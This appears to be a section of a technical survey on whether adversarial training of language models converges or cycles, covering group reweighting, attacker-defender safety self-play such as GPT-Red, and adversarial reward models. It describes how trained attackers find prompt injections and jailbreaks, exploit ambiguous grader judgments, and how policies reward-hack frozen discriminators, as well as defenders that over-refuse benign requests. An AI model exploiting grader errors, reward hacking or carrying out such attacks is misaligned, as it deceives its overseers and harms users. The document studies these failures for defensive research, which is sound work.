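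Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF with GPT-2 on film reviews. The majority group (80%) preferred positive reviews, and the minority group (20%) preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. The two preferences barely conflict, since a review can easily be both positive and short.

In a larger test with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated the labelers. On three pairs of preferences, MaxMin-RLHF beat the starting model in 55.6% to 60% of comparisons judged by the second group's preferences. A model trained with a single reward model, on data where that group was outnumbered ten to one, won 45% to 46%. Each figure comes from 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on all three pairs. The results cover only the finished models, not which group the algorithm chose in each round, so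 they don't show whether training settled or kept switching between groups.

Sagawa and colleagues are better known for another finding, that group DRO needed early stopping or a stronger penalty than usual on the network's parameters to improve the worst group's test accuracy. A large network can fit all its training data, in which case every group's training loss goes to zero and the group weights make little difference to the result. The groups can still fare very differently on new data. For GR-DPO, flat group weights may therefore show only that the model has memorized the comparisons, and that the game has ended because no group has any training loss left. Finding the group that is really worst off then requires a separate set of comparisons.

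### Weights that swing

The clearest swings come from speech recognition, where *CTC-DRO* (2025) plots the weights of several languages while group DRO trains a single model. The weights fluctuate widely, come close to 0 or 1 at times, and stay concentrated on one language for long periods while the others get almost none. Multiplicative weights produces this pattern of long plateaus and quick switches once play has drifted toward the boundary. The smoothed method that *CTC-DRO* proposes spreads the weight more evenly, with less fluctuation, and keeps Japanese, the worst-performing language, among the two with the highest weights.

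Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, found something similar in a language model. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO on three kinds of puzzle: Countdown, where the model uses arithmetic to reach a target number; Zebra, a logic puzzle; and ARC, where the model infers a rule from examples. With an adversary that targets only the worst task, the weights quickly collapsed onto that task, then jumped to another when it became the worst. Countdown got almost no weight after the early steps.

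Either cycling or steady progress could produce this plot. Under steady progress, the weight jumps when the favored task overtakes neglected tasks that have stayed where they are. In a cycle, the neglected task would have to get worse and then recover. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the developers trained on the puzzle families one after another, and accuracy on the earlier families fell once training had moved on. Such forgetting could drive a cycle, but it doesn't prove that one occurred.

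The run was also short for observing cycles. The main method updates the weights' logits with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.025, which moves each logit by roughly 0.025 per step. If the strict version used the same settings, it would take about 100 steps to go from equal weights to 99% on one task, and about 200 more to swing from there to 99% on another. A run of 720 steps would then have room for perhaps three such swings.

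Ramesh, Ji and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one shrinks the logits slightly at every step, which pulls the weights toward uniform. On three tasks, a shrinkage of 0.01 stopped the collapse and gave a worst-task accuracy close to that of their main method. On nine tasks, the same shrinkage gave a lower worst-task accuracy than DAPO, a GRPO variant that ignores the group weights and discards prompts the model always or never solves, while a shrinkage of 0.0005 did better than the baselines. The tradeoff is the same as with a KL penalty, except that shrinkage damps the adversary and biases training toward average performance.

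The other remedy, their main method, scores each task by

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the task's current reward and $I_k$ is the latest change in its training objective. Tasks with low scores gain weight, so a weak task that is already improving gains less. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues introduced the term to keep any task from stagnating, but it resembles an optimistic update, which also adds the latest change to the current payoff. In the quadratic example with small steps, adding the change in the loss with coefficient $k$ raises the rate of inward motion from $c$ to $c + 2k$, so the players would converge even without curvature. The correspondence is loose, because $I_k$ and $J_k$ measure different quantities.

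With this signal, the weights shifted from Countdown toward Zebra after about 50 steps, once Countdown had overtaken it. The full method reached a worst-task accuracy of 58.8%, against 52.6% for DAPO. Part of that gain doesn't depend on the adversary. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the sampled answers get the same reward, and this happens much more often on ARC than on Zebra. A sampler that corrects for this reached 54.6% with fixed equal weights. Without the sampler, the adversary gave ARC an average weight of about 0.80, but ARC made up only about 0.45 of the usable training data. A plot of the weights may therefore misrepresent how much the policy trains on each task.

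### Weights that drift, and weights that are only noisy

In other runs, such as those in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), the weights of minority groups drift steadily upward and those of majority groups drift downward until the end of training. This is consistent with an equilibrium in which the same groups remain the hardest.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by how often the current model solves them within eight attempts. Their adversary weights each group in proportion to the exponential of a moving average of its loss, so older losses count for less. Heatmaps of the weights for Qwen3 models of three sizes show what they call a traveling wave. The weight shifts from groups of rarely solved problems toward groups of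 often solved ones, and the problems themselves move into those groups later, as the model improves.

A problem changes groups when the model learns to solve it, so weight that returned to a group would fall on different problems than before. The wave is therefore not half of a cycle. Detecting cycling would require following a fixed set of problems and checking whether the model loses the ability to solve them.

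It is also unclear how closely this adversary tracks the worst group. It scores groups by their GRPO loss, and Ramesh, Ji and colleagues point out that the GRPO objective can be zero whether every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The adversary may therefore fail to upweight problems that the model never solves. This could be one reason the weights favor problems of medium difficulty, which may well be better for learning.

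Panaganti and colleagues cite the usual guarantee for average iterates in convex games, but treat it as a guiding principle for deep networks rather than a theorem about them. Their main results come from each run's peak checkpoint, so they give little evidence of where training would have settled. By that measure, the adversary raised the share of problems the 4-billion-parameter model solved within eight attempts from 56.3% to 63.7%. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, a group DRO baseline with fixed problem classes narrowed to about 12 groups, while their method kept using about 24. Worst-group accuracy was 33.9% for plain GRPO, 37.7% for the group DRO baseline, and 39.6% for their method.

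Noise can make weights swing even without a cycle. *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (2021) computed the equilibrium weights of a small game at every step, using losses and gradients estimated on small batches. Slight errors in the estimates led to very different equilibria, so the weights fluctuated strongly. The remedy was to update a running set of weights gradually. To tell noise from cycling, a developer can repeat the run with larger batches, which should shrink noisy swings but leave a cycle's period and size roughly unchanged.

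Some newer methods limit the adversary's effect on the policy. *STaR-DRO* (2026) smooths the groups' losses over time and gives a group extra emphasis only for the part of its weight above the uniform level, up to a cap. Groups that are not unusually hard keep their normal influence. This prevents a group from getting too little weight, as Countdown did. But the policy no longer trains on the adversary's actual weights, so the two aren't playing exactly the same zero-sum game, and the regret theorem doesn't apply unchanged.

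Group reweighting does have one advantage over the other adversarial methods when it comes to measuring convergence. The adversary's best response is simply to put all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so its share of the duality gap is

$$\max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\theta) - \sum_g \alpha_g \mathcal{L}_g(\theta),$$

which a developer can compute from the group losses of any checkpoint. The policy's share is harder, because it requires training a new policy with the weights held fixed. In the quadratic example, the adversary's share touches zero twice in every turn, each time $\theta$ passes through its equilibrium value while the weights are still far from theirs. A single small value therefore proves little, but values that keep rising again at a constant step size, by more than the sampling noise, would be a sign that the players have not settled.

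## Training an attacker and a defender together

In attacker-defender training the adversary is a language model that can choose any prompt it is able to write, whereas the adversary in GR-DPO controls only a few weights. Researchers can't find the attacker's best response by comparing a short list of options, so they have to judge convergence from the training record and by testing saved models against each other.

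### The loop

The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers it, and a judge scores both models so that raising one's score lowers the other's. Reinforcement learning then makes each model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, and the next round begins.

Liu and colleagues use one model for both roles, with separate instructions for each. The attacker gets a harmful or benign request and rewrites it. A classifier called WildGuard then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. If $h$ is the reward for a harmless answer and $c$ the reward for choosing correctly between refusing and answering, the defender receives:

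| | Prompt judged harmful | Prompt judged benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | $h + c$ | $h - c$ |
| **Answers harmlessly** | $h - c$ | $h + c$ |
| **Answers harmfully** | $-h - c$ | $-h + c$ |

The attacker receives the negative of each entry, so it can also win by getting the defender to refuse a benign request. This keeps the defender from refusing everything.

Because the attacker and defender share one set of weights, both change at once. In the small games, simultaneous updates spiral outward unless something damps them. Here, a weak KL penalty toward the starting model damps them somewhat.

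### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues' theorem applies to a simplified version of this game. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores at least 0, and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The theorem states that at any Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could limit the defender's payoff to −1 by always sending that prompt. The defender would then do better to refuse everything, which earns 0 against any attacker, so the pair wouldn't be an equilibrium.

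The argument depends on refusal being a safe fallback. With the rewards in the table, refusing everything guarantees the defender a reward of $h - c$, while a harmful answer can earn it as much as $c - h$. The proof therefore carries over only if $h$ is larger than $c$. If $c$ is larger, the defender earns more by giving a harmful answer to a supposedly benign prompt than by refusing it.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. For a defender that samples its answers, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. A defender could give an excellent answer half the time and an unsafe one half the time and still meet that condition. This can happen at an equilibrium if the defender's average score on some other prompt is already zero, because the attacker then gains nothing by switching to the prompt with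 the mixed answers.

None of this shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Matching pennies also has an equilibrium, but its players circle around it. Liu and colleagues say that the theorem does not guarantee convergence. During training, the defender's rate of harmless answers stabilizes near 100%, which they take as a sign that the defender approaches the safe region. But that rate measures success against the attacks the defender meets in training, and a defender can do well against those while remaining exploitable by other attacks.

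The theorem provides a simple test of whether training reached an equilibrium. After training, their 14-billion-parameter defender still gave harmful answers to 37% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, down from 74%. An attacker free to send those prompts would do better than the trained attacker, which loses nearly every exchange, so the trained pair is not at an equilibrium of the full game.

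### When this game should cycle

Theory predicts cycling when the best policy has to keep randomizing, but a defender often doesn't need to randomize because it sees the prompt before it answers. If it can learn each answer separately, giving every prompt its highest-scoring answer is the best policy against any attacker. Fixing one weakness then doesn't undo earlier fixes, and the attacker moves to the weakest remaining prompt. The defender improves steadily, though attack success rates may swing as this happens.

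The prediction changes if the defender can't tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Take $h = 2$ and $c = 1$, and suppose that a harmful and a benign prompt look the same to the defender. Its payoffs are:

| | Attacker sends the harmful prompt | Attacker sends the benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender refuses** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defender answers** | −3 | 3 |

This is an asymmetric version of matching pennies. At equilibrium, the defender refuses 75% of the time and the attacker sends the harmful prompt 25% of the time. Plain multiplicative weights would circle this point. Even at equilibrium, the defender answers the harmful prompt 25% of the time, although its average score on that prompt is a comfortable 1.5.

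Shared weights can have a similar effect even when the defender can distinguish between prompts, because training it to refuse one prompt may change its answers to others. In such a cycle, periods of harmful answers would alternate with periods of needless refusals, which an overall safety score could easily miss.

### Rewards for helpfulness and validity

*Learning to Attack and Defend* trains the attacker and the defender as two separate models. The attacker trains for ten steps with the defender frozen, then the defender trains for ten steps with the attacker frozen, and the cycle repeats. A judge gives a score $A$ for how far the defender's answer meets the harmful objective and a score $P$ for how faithful and coherent the attacker's prompt is. Half of the defender's training prompts are benign requests from a fixed dataset, and its answers to these receive a helpfulness score $H$.

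Before normalization, the payoffs for a single-turn exchange are roughly

$$u_{\text{attacker}} = A(a,d) + \tfrac12 P(a), \qquad u_{\text{defender}} = 1 - A(a,d) + H(d),$$

where $a$ and $d$ are the players' strategies. They add up to $1 + \frac12 P(a) + H(d)$, which isn't constant. Both players can gain at once if the attacker writes more coherent prompts and the defender gives more helpful answers, so the game is not exactly zero-sum.

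However, $P$ depends only on the attacker and $H$ only on the defender. Consider the zero-sum game in which the attacker maximizes, and the defender minimizes,

$$f(a,d) = A(a,d) + \tfrac12 P(a) - H(d).$$

$H(d)$ is constant for the attacker and $P(a)$ is constant for the defender, so each player ranks its own choices exactly as before. The two games therefore have the same equilibria and the same gradients, and in this idealized form the theory still applies when the extra rewards are added.

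The actual updates depart from it because the method divides each type of reward by its spread among the sampled answers. If the defender blocks nearly every attack, the spread of $A$ shrinks and the remaining differences in $A$ get more weight. The balance between attack success and prompt quality then depends on the opponent, which no fixed payoff $f$ reproduces.

The validity reward also weakens the safety guarantee. An attacker that switches from a perfectly coherent prompt to an incoherent one loses half a point, so it won't exploit a weakness that gains it less than that. A defender could therefore be at equilibrium and still be vulnerable to incoherent prompts, which someone attacking a deployed model can use without penalty.

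The game in *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's report on an attacker of the same name, is not zero-sum for a more basic reason. An invalid attack earns nothing, and the defender must both resist the attack and finish its original task. If an attack fails but distracts the defender from its task, neither player earns a reward. Task completion depends on both players' choices, so the terms can't be separated as above.

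On the payoff $xy$, ten steps against a frozen opponent add up to one step ten times as long, so play still follows a closed loop if ten times the step size is below 2. Alternating after every step should therefore behave much the same way. *Learning to Attack and Defend* compared the two schedules over three seeds. Switching after every step instead of every ten raised the rate of harmful answers from 4.9% to 6.0% on HarmBench and from 22.9% to 28.2% on DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts, but both differences are within about one standard deviation.

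In the main co-training run, the attacker began with high rewards because it had already trained alone. The defender then improved, and both players' rewards fluctuated until they leveled off after around 500 steps, which was also the maximum length of the run. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which normally ends close to zero, so the plateau may reflect the schedule rather than an equilibrium. Helpfulness stayed high throughout, so there is no sign of waves of needless refusals. However, the attacker gets no reward for provoking needless refusals, which removes one cause of these waves.

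### GPT-Red's swings and its cross-play matrix

The strongest evidence on whether such training goes in cycles comes from OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026. The attacker looks for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model reads while working for someone else. It can test several drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack, and only the final attack determines the rewards.

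OpenAI first studied the dynamics in smaller, controlled runs. The attacker was an internal model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and the defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Simple strategies appeared early, and some of the more complex ones appeared only late in training.

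Steady progress can produce such swings too, so results against fixed opponents are more informative. On held-out tests, the defender's robustness rose roughly monotonically. OpenAI also built a cross-play matrix for one task by testing saved attackers against saved defenders from throughout training. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly every defender.

A pure cycle could not produce this matrix, because when players return to old strategies, later attackers lose some of their success against any given defender and then regain it. In the matching pennies run, the payoffs changed sign from one checkpoint to another. A defender that temporarily catches up with an attacker that keeps improving better explains the dips in *GPT-Red*.

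The matrix doesn't rule out a small cycle on top of steady progress. Suppose the log-odds that an attacker from step $t$ beats a defender from step $s$ are

$$g\,(t-s) + k\sin\!\Big(\frac{2\pi(t-s)}{T}\Big),$$

where $g$ is the rate of progress, $k$ the size of the cyclic part and $T$ its period. Later attackers never do worse against any defender as long as $k \le gT/2\pi$. If progress adds one point of log-odds per cycle, a cyclic part of up to 0.16 would cause no reversals. Near even odds, that is a swing of about four percentage points in either direction. A short cycle could also fall between the saved checkpoints.

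The result is also mainly about the attacker. Showing that the defender isn't cycling would require evidence that later defenders resist nearly all saved attackers better than earlier defenders do. The held-out robustness curve suggests that they do, but it doesn't replace this comparison. Neither result shows that the pair is near equilibrium, since steady improvement means that at least one player can still gain.

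OpenAI then scaled up the method. It started the attacker from GPT-5.5, trained it against a range of defenders, and used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. In a replica of a public red-teaming competition, the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants, according to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*.

The production model GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. Because the attacker was fixed, this stage was ordinary training and could not cycle. The *GPT-Red* announcement reports that 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. But on deliberately difficult held-out attacks, datasets and domains, GPT-5.6's success rate ranges from just over 50% to 89%, though label errors lower some of these scores. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 would be a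 better test of how exploitable it still is.

### Attackers that narrow

In OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. This is expected from optimization, because the payoff doesn't reward variety. If one strategy works most often against the current defender, always using it is a best response.

When an attacker faces several defenders with different weaknesses and can probe its opponent, it does best by finding out which defender it faces and adapting to it. OpenAI trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks often didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned several specialized strategies. This mix of strategies also makes it harder for a defender to succeed by blocking just one kind of attack.

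*Learning to Attack and Defend* tried to restore diversity by making the attacker's word choice less predictable. A bonus for unpredictability raised the average distance between attacks on the same objective from 0.30 to 0.34, but lowered the success rate from 84% to 73%. A second method changed neither figure. The attackers varied their wording but mostly kept the same few framings. They were all tested against a fixed defender, so the results don't show whether a defender that adapted would have forced them to change.

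Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed the narrowing in three runs with a defender that did adapt. Each of 12 rounds updated a Qwen2.5-14B attacker twice and a Phi-4-mini defender once. Tava measured the average distance between attacks written for the same harmful objective, relative to the untrained attacker:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
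| Diversity after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Diversity after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Diversity after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First-attempt success, untrained attacker | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The success rates are against the original defender, so they measure the attacker's progress separately from the defender's. In two runs, diversity rose before it fell, reaching as much as 1.66 times its starting value. In the first run, it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18 before falling again. Longer attacks account for part of the final decline, but comparing attacks of similar length still gives values of 0.68 to 0.72.

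One family of framings accounted for none of the untrained attacker's successes but 63% of its successes in the last three updates. In a cycle, the defender would eventually have learned to resist this family and the attacker would have switched to another. But the attacker's median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% to 40%, so training put little pressure on it to switch. This may be the long plateau before a switch, or the defender may have learned too slowly ever to force one. Twenty-four attacker updates are too few to tell. Tava also included no run with a frozen defender, so the experiment doesn't show whether co-training caused the attacker to concentrate on one family or slowed that process.

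Liu and colleagues made that comparison, and their results show that co-training can help sustain diversity but doesn't guarantee it. Against a fixed defender, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks. With co-training, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. But when they removed the attacker's and defender's private reasoning before each response, co-training produced the least diverse attacks of all the variants they compared.

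### Fixed and co-trained opponents

For the defender, Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of prompts. Both versions of Qwen2.5-14B in this comparison also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the quality of their answers:

| Harmful answers to adversarial prompts | Starting model | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
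| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play did better than training on the fixed set on three of the four benchmarks. However, the fixed set contained only the plain seed requests, while self-play added the attacker's rewrites. Some of the improvement may come from training on adversarial prompts of any kind, rather than from the attacker adapting. Comparing self-play with a frozen attacker that writes new prompts throughout training would separate the two effects.

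In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI trained defenders against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. Defenders improved fastest and ended up most robust against the attacker that learned with them. When only the attacker was trained, it became good at breaking the defender it trained against but did worse against others. Training against an opponent that adapts thus seems to help both attackers and defenders generalize.

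*Learning to Attack and Defend* varied the attacker's strength. The same 7-billion-parameter defender gave harmful answers to 31.7% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts after training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and to 21.2% after training with a 14-billion-parameter one. On HarmBench, the rates were 8.1% and 4.7%, compared with 18.8% before training. Each of these results comes from a single run. In a separate three-seed test, starting with an untrained attacker raised the average WildJailbreak rate from 21.8% to 32.1%, though with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. A weak attacker gives the defender little to learn from, because almost every answer earns the same reward. A run can then appear to have converged only because the attacker has stopped finding successful attacks.

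Liu and colleagues also removed the safety training from a Llama model and compared eight checkpoints from self-play with eight from training on fixed prompts. The self-play checkpoints varied less across benchmarks. A large cycle in the defender would probably increase that variation, so this is modest evidence against one.

### What the judge and the tests can miss

An attacker trained against a judge also searches for the judge's mistakes. *GPT-Red* reports that attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases in which an automatic grader counted a reasonable answer as a violation. Even if a judge mislabels only one prompt in a thousand, an attacker that finds such a prompt can send it every time. The defender then learns to satisfy the judge on a case where the judge is wrong.

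Liu and colleagues checked whether their gains depended on the training judge. They trained one model with a different classifier as the judge, Qwen3Guard, and evaluated it with WildGuard. It did better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 safety measures, which is evidence against simple overfitting to one judge. But the two judges may miss some of the same attacks, and this comparison would not detect that.

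The tested prompts are also a tiny part of what an attacker could write. Liu and colleagues train on single exchanges, and an attack spread over several turns still succeeded on 66% of the harmful objectives tested against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76%. GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks, images and requests for prohibited content than on text-based prompt injections. Even at a failure rate of 0.05%, about one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, and an attacker who can automate attempts may need only one success.

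Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's runs, because GPT-Red and the model used as the attacker in the controlled experiments are internal, and few groups have the compute. The cross-play test needs much less compute. A run like one of Tava's yields 24 trained attackers and 12 trained defenders. Testing every pair on 208 attacks per attacker would take about 60,000 answers, less than twice the number of attacks each run generated for training.

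## Reward models trained against the policy

In attacker-defender training, a fixed judge scores both players. A developer can instead train the judge against the policy, mainly to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in a fixed reward model.

Existing methods give the reward model different tasks. In GAD and RARO, it learns to tell the policy's answers from those of an expert or a stronger model. In APRM and Adv-RM, it learns to reject bad answers that another model wrote to fool it. In PET, it learns to rate the answers the policy favors as low as it can while still fitting the human comparisons. Whether such training can cycle depends on the payoffs and on whether both players keep learning.

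### Telling the policy's answers from an expert's

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, using only the teacher's text. They call the method generative adversarial distillation, or GAD. The student is the policy, and its opponent is a discriminator $D$, a reward model that gives each answer a score. The two compete over

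$$V(\pi, D) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big)\big],$$

where $y_T$ is the teacher's answer to a prompt and $y_S$ the student's. The discriminator minimizes $V$ and the student maximizes it, so the game is zero-sum as written. It uses the ordinary reward-model loss, with the teacher's answer always in the place of the preferred one.

$V$ is linear in the student's probabilities and convex in the discriminator's scores, so the minimax theorem applies if the scores are bounded. At equilibrium, the student's distribution equals the teacher's, so the discriminator cannot distinguish their answers and gives every answer the same score.

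In practice the student maximizes its average score $D(y_S)$ instead of $V$. Without a KL penalty, this leaves the equilibria unchanged, because a higher score always contributes more to $V$, so the same answers are best under both objectives. The gradients differ, however, and GRPO, which updates the student, also rescales the rewards within each group of answers.

The discriminator's loss has a useful property that matching pennies lacks. Suppose the teacher gives two answers, A and B, equally often. Write $u$ for the amount by which the student's probability of A exceeds one half, and $d$ for the discriminator's score for A minus its score for B. Near equilibrium, simultaneous gradient steps on $V$ give

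$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \tfrac{\eta}{2}d_t, \qquad d_{t+1} = \big(1-\tfrac{\eta}{8}\big)d_t - \tfrac{\eta}{2}u_t.$$

In suitable coordinates, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1 - \eta/8 + \eta^2/4$, so the players spiral inward for any $\eta$ below 0.5. With small steps, each full turn of the spiral brings them about 55% closer to equilibrium. As in GR-DPO, the damping comes from the curvature of the logistic loss, but here the opponent supplies it. The damping weakens when the discriminator's scores are far apart.

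### The payoffs in RARO

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a related game to teach reasoning from expert answers alone. In their method, RARO, a single language model plays both roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it compares that answer with the expert's and either names the better one or declares a tie. The payoffs are:

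| Critic's verdict | Critic earns | Policy earns | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tie, on Countdown and DeepMath | 0.55 | 0.6 | 1.15 |
| Tie, on poetry | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

In this version of Countdown the target is always 24, and DeepMath is a set of general mathematics problems. Without ties, the payoffs would always add up to 1 and the game would be equivalent to a zero-sum game, but ties let both players gain at once.

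The critic's expected reward is linear in the probabilities of its verdicts, so it lacks the curvature that damps GAD. The game is matching pennies again if, for example, half of the expert's poems rhyme and the policy writes a rhyming poem with probability $q$. When the critic sees one poem that rhymes and one that doesn't, the rhyming one is the expert's with probability $1-q$. If $q > 1/2$, the critic does best to pick the unrhymed poem as the expert's, and the policy then does best to stop rhyming.

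A tie reward above 0.5 lets the players settle anywhere in a range of $q$. At 0.55, the critic does best by declaring a tie whenever its best guess is less than 55% likely to be right, which here means whenever $q$ is between 0.45 and 0.55. The policy then receives 0.6 whatever it writes, so neither player gains by changing strategy. At 0.5, the value used for poetry, a tie never beats the critic's best guess, and the range shrinks to a single point.

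The training curves fit this account. On poetry, with a 7-billion-parameter model, both players' rewards oscillated, and the policy's score on held-out prompts oscillated around a rising trend. On Countdown and DeepMath, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rewards were stable. The policy also gains nothing by randomizing on a mathematics problem with one right answer, so in theory it should cycle less there even with the same tie reward. But the runs differ in task, model size, tie reward and the weight on each player's loss, any of which could explain the contrast. Cai and colleagues leave open whether the oscillations reflect several equally valid poetic styles or an instability that harms the result.

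The flat reward curves are also weaker evidence of equilibrium than they look, because after about 150 steps around 70% of the critic's outputs were ties, and every tie gives the policy the same reward.

On DeepMath, RARO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 29.6% to 41.3%. The best other method without an automatic answer checker reached 37.7%, and training with one reached 50.9%. These figures come from the checkpoint with the best validation score, which may not be the last iterate.

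On Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one, and its accuracy fell late in training. The same happened when an automatic checker supplied the reward, so an adversary isn't needed to explain this decline, at least.

### Cycling in RARO without replay

Cai and colleagues report that the policy learned to cycle through a fixed set of strategies that fooled the critic. This is one of the closest accounts in language-model training to the cycling in small games. To counter it, they store every past answer from the policy in a replay buffer. Half of the critic's training pairs come from this buffer and half from the current batch, while the policy trains only on fresh answers.

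They removed each component of RARO in turn, with these results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Version | DeepMath accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason before its verdict | 35.9% |
| No replay | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The 5.9-point drop without replay is a little over twice the standard error of the difference. These errors come from resampling the test questions, so they leave out variation between training runs.

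In runs without reasoning, the critic always declared a tie, so the policy had nothing to learn from. When the critic judged answers one at a time, the policy's reward became much noisier. Without replay, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually declared ties by default, which effectively stopped learning.

The published evidence for the cycle is this reward curve. A policy that kept finding new strategies could produce similar swings, so the curve alone can't show that old strategies returned. A cross-play matrix of saved critics and saved answers would show whether they did.

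If the policy did cycle, the cause was probably forgetting rather than the rotation that occurs in matching pennies. A critic that sees the answer, like a defender that sees the prompt first, can learn to catch a new trick without unlearning an old one, unless the old trick disappears from its training data, which replay prevents.

Replay does not cure rotation. On the payoff $xy$ with infinitely small steps, players without replay follow a perfect circle. Now let the adversary respond half to the policy's current $x$ and half to a fading average of its past values, whose mean age is 10 time units:

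$$\dot x = -y, \qquad \dot y = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 \bar x, \qquad \dot{\bar x} = \tfrac{1}{10}(x - \bar x).$$

Each rotation around the equilibrium takes about 9 time units and leaves the players about 50% further from it. The adversary reacts partly to past versions of the policy, so it responds late and both players overshoot. Fictitious play has the same weakness. If rotation had caused the swings in RARO, replay should not have remedied them so effectively.

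The distinction affects what a developer should try. A critic that forgets needs old examples or more capacity, whereas players that rotate need damping.

### A frozen discriminator and a co-trained one

GAD's experiments compare a reward model that keeps learning with a frozen one. To make the frozen one, Chi and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's answers for one epoch and froze it. They then trained a discriminator on the frozen student's output for two epochs, froze the discriminator, and used it as the reward model.

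The student began to exploit the frozen discriminator after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were unlike the teacher's. Chi and colleagues saw no such exploitation when the discriminator learned alongside the student, and they describe that training as stable for thousands of steps. Their standard run has about 2,400 steps, and the first third is a warm-up before adversarial training begins.

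The run with a frozen discriminator failed through ordinary reward hacking. Letting the discriminator learn removes this failure and makes cycling possible, but the results show no sign of cycling.

However, the comparison relies mainly on answer length, which could stay the same if a policy rotated among styles of similar length. For their main results, Chi and colleagues also chose the highest-scoring checkpoint among those with acceptable answer lengths. On the main test set, the chosen 7-billion-parameter student still averaged 414 tokens per answer, against 329 for the teacher and 345 for the student before training. Co-training may have slowed the growth in length rather than stopped it.

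The balance between the student and the discriminator also mattered. When the discriminator skipped its warm-up, the student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 it reached by only imitating the teacher's text. For a 3-billion-parameter student, replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8. A stronger discriminator would do no harm in the idealized game, since the equilibrium is the same. But a neural student needs scores that distinguish its better answers from its worse ones, and Chi and colleagues suggest that an unbalanced opponent provides less useful feedback.

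### Persistent negatives

A discriminator trained alongside the policy has to keep adapting because the policy changes with every update. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) addresses this by adding replay to GAD. Half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of recent comparisons between teacher and student answers. As in RARO, the policy trains only on fresh answers.

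Their analysis starts from the best possible discriminator. For a teacher distribution $\tau$ and a distribution $q$ of student answers, the score that minimizes the loss is

$$r^*(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. With two answers A and B, the loss depends on their score gap $d$ through $\tau_A q_B \log(1+e^{-d}) + \tau_B q_A \log(1+e^{d})$, which is smallest when $e^d = \tau_A q_B / (\tau_B q_A)$.

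Ma and colleagues give an example in which the teacher chooses A 80% of the time and the student 20%. Then $e^d = 0.64/0.04 = 16$, and the gap in A's favor is 2.77. If the pool contains A and B equally often and supplies half of the student answers, the mixture has 35% A and 65% B, so $e^d = 0.52/0.07 = 7.43$ and the gap falls to 2.01. The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores depend less on the student's latest behavior.

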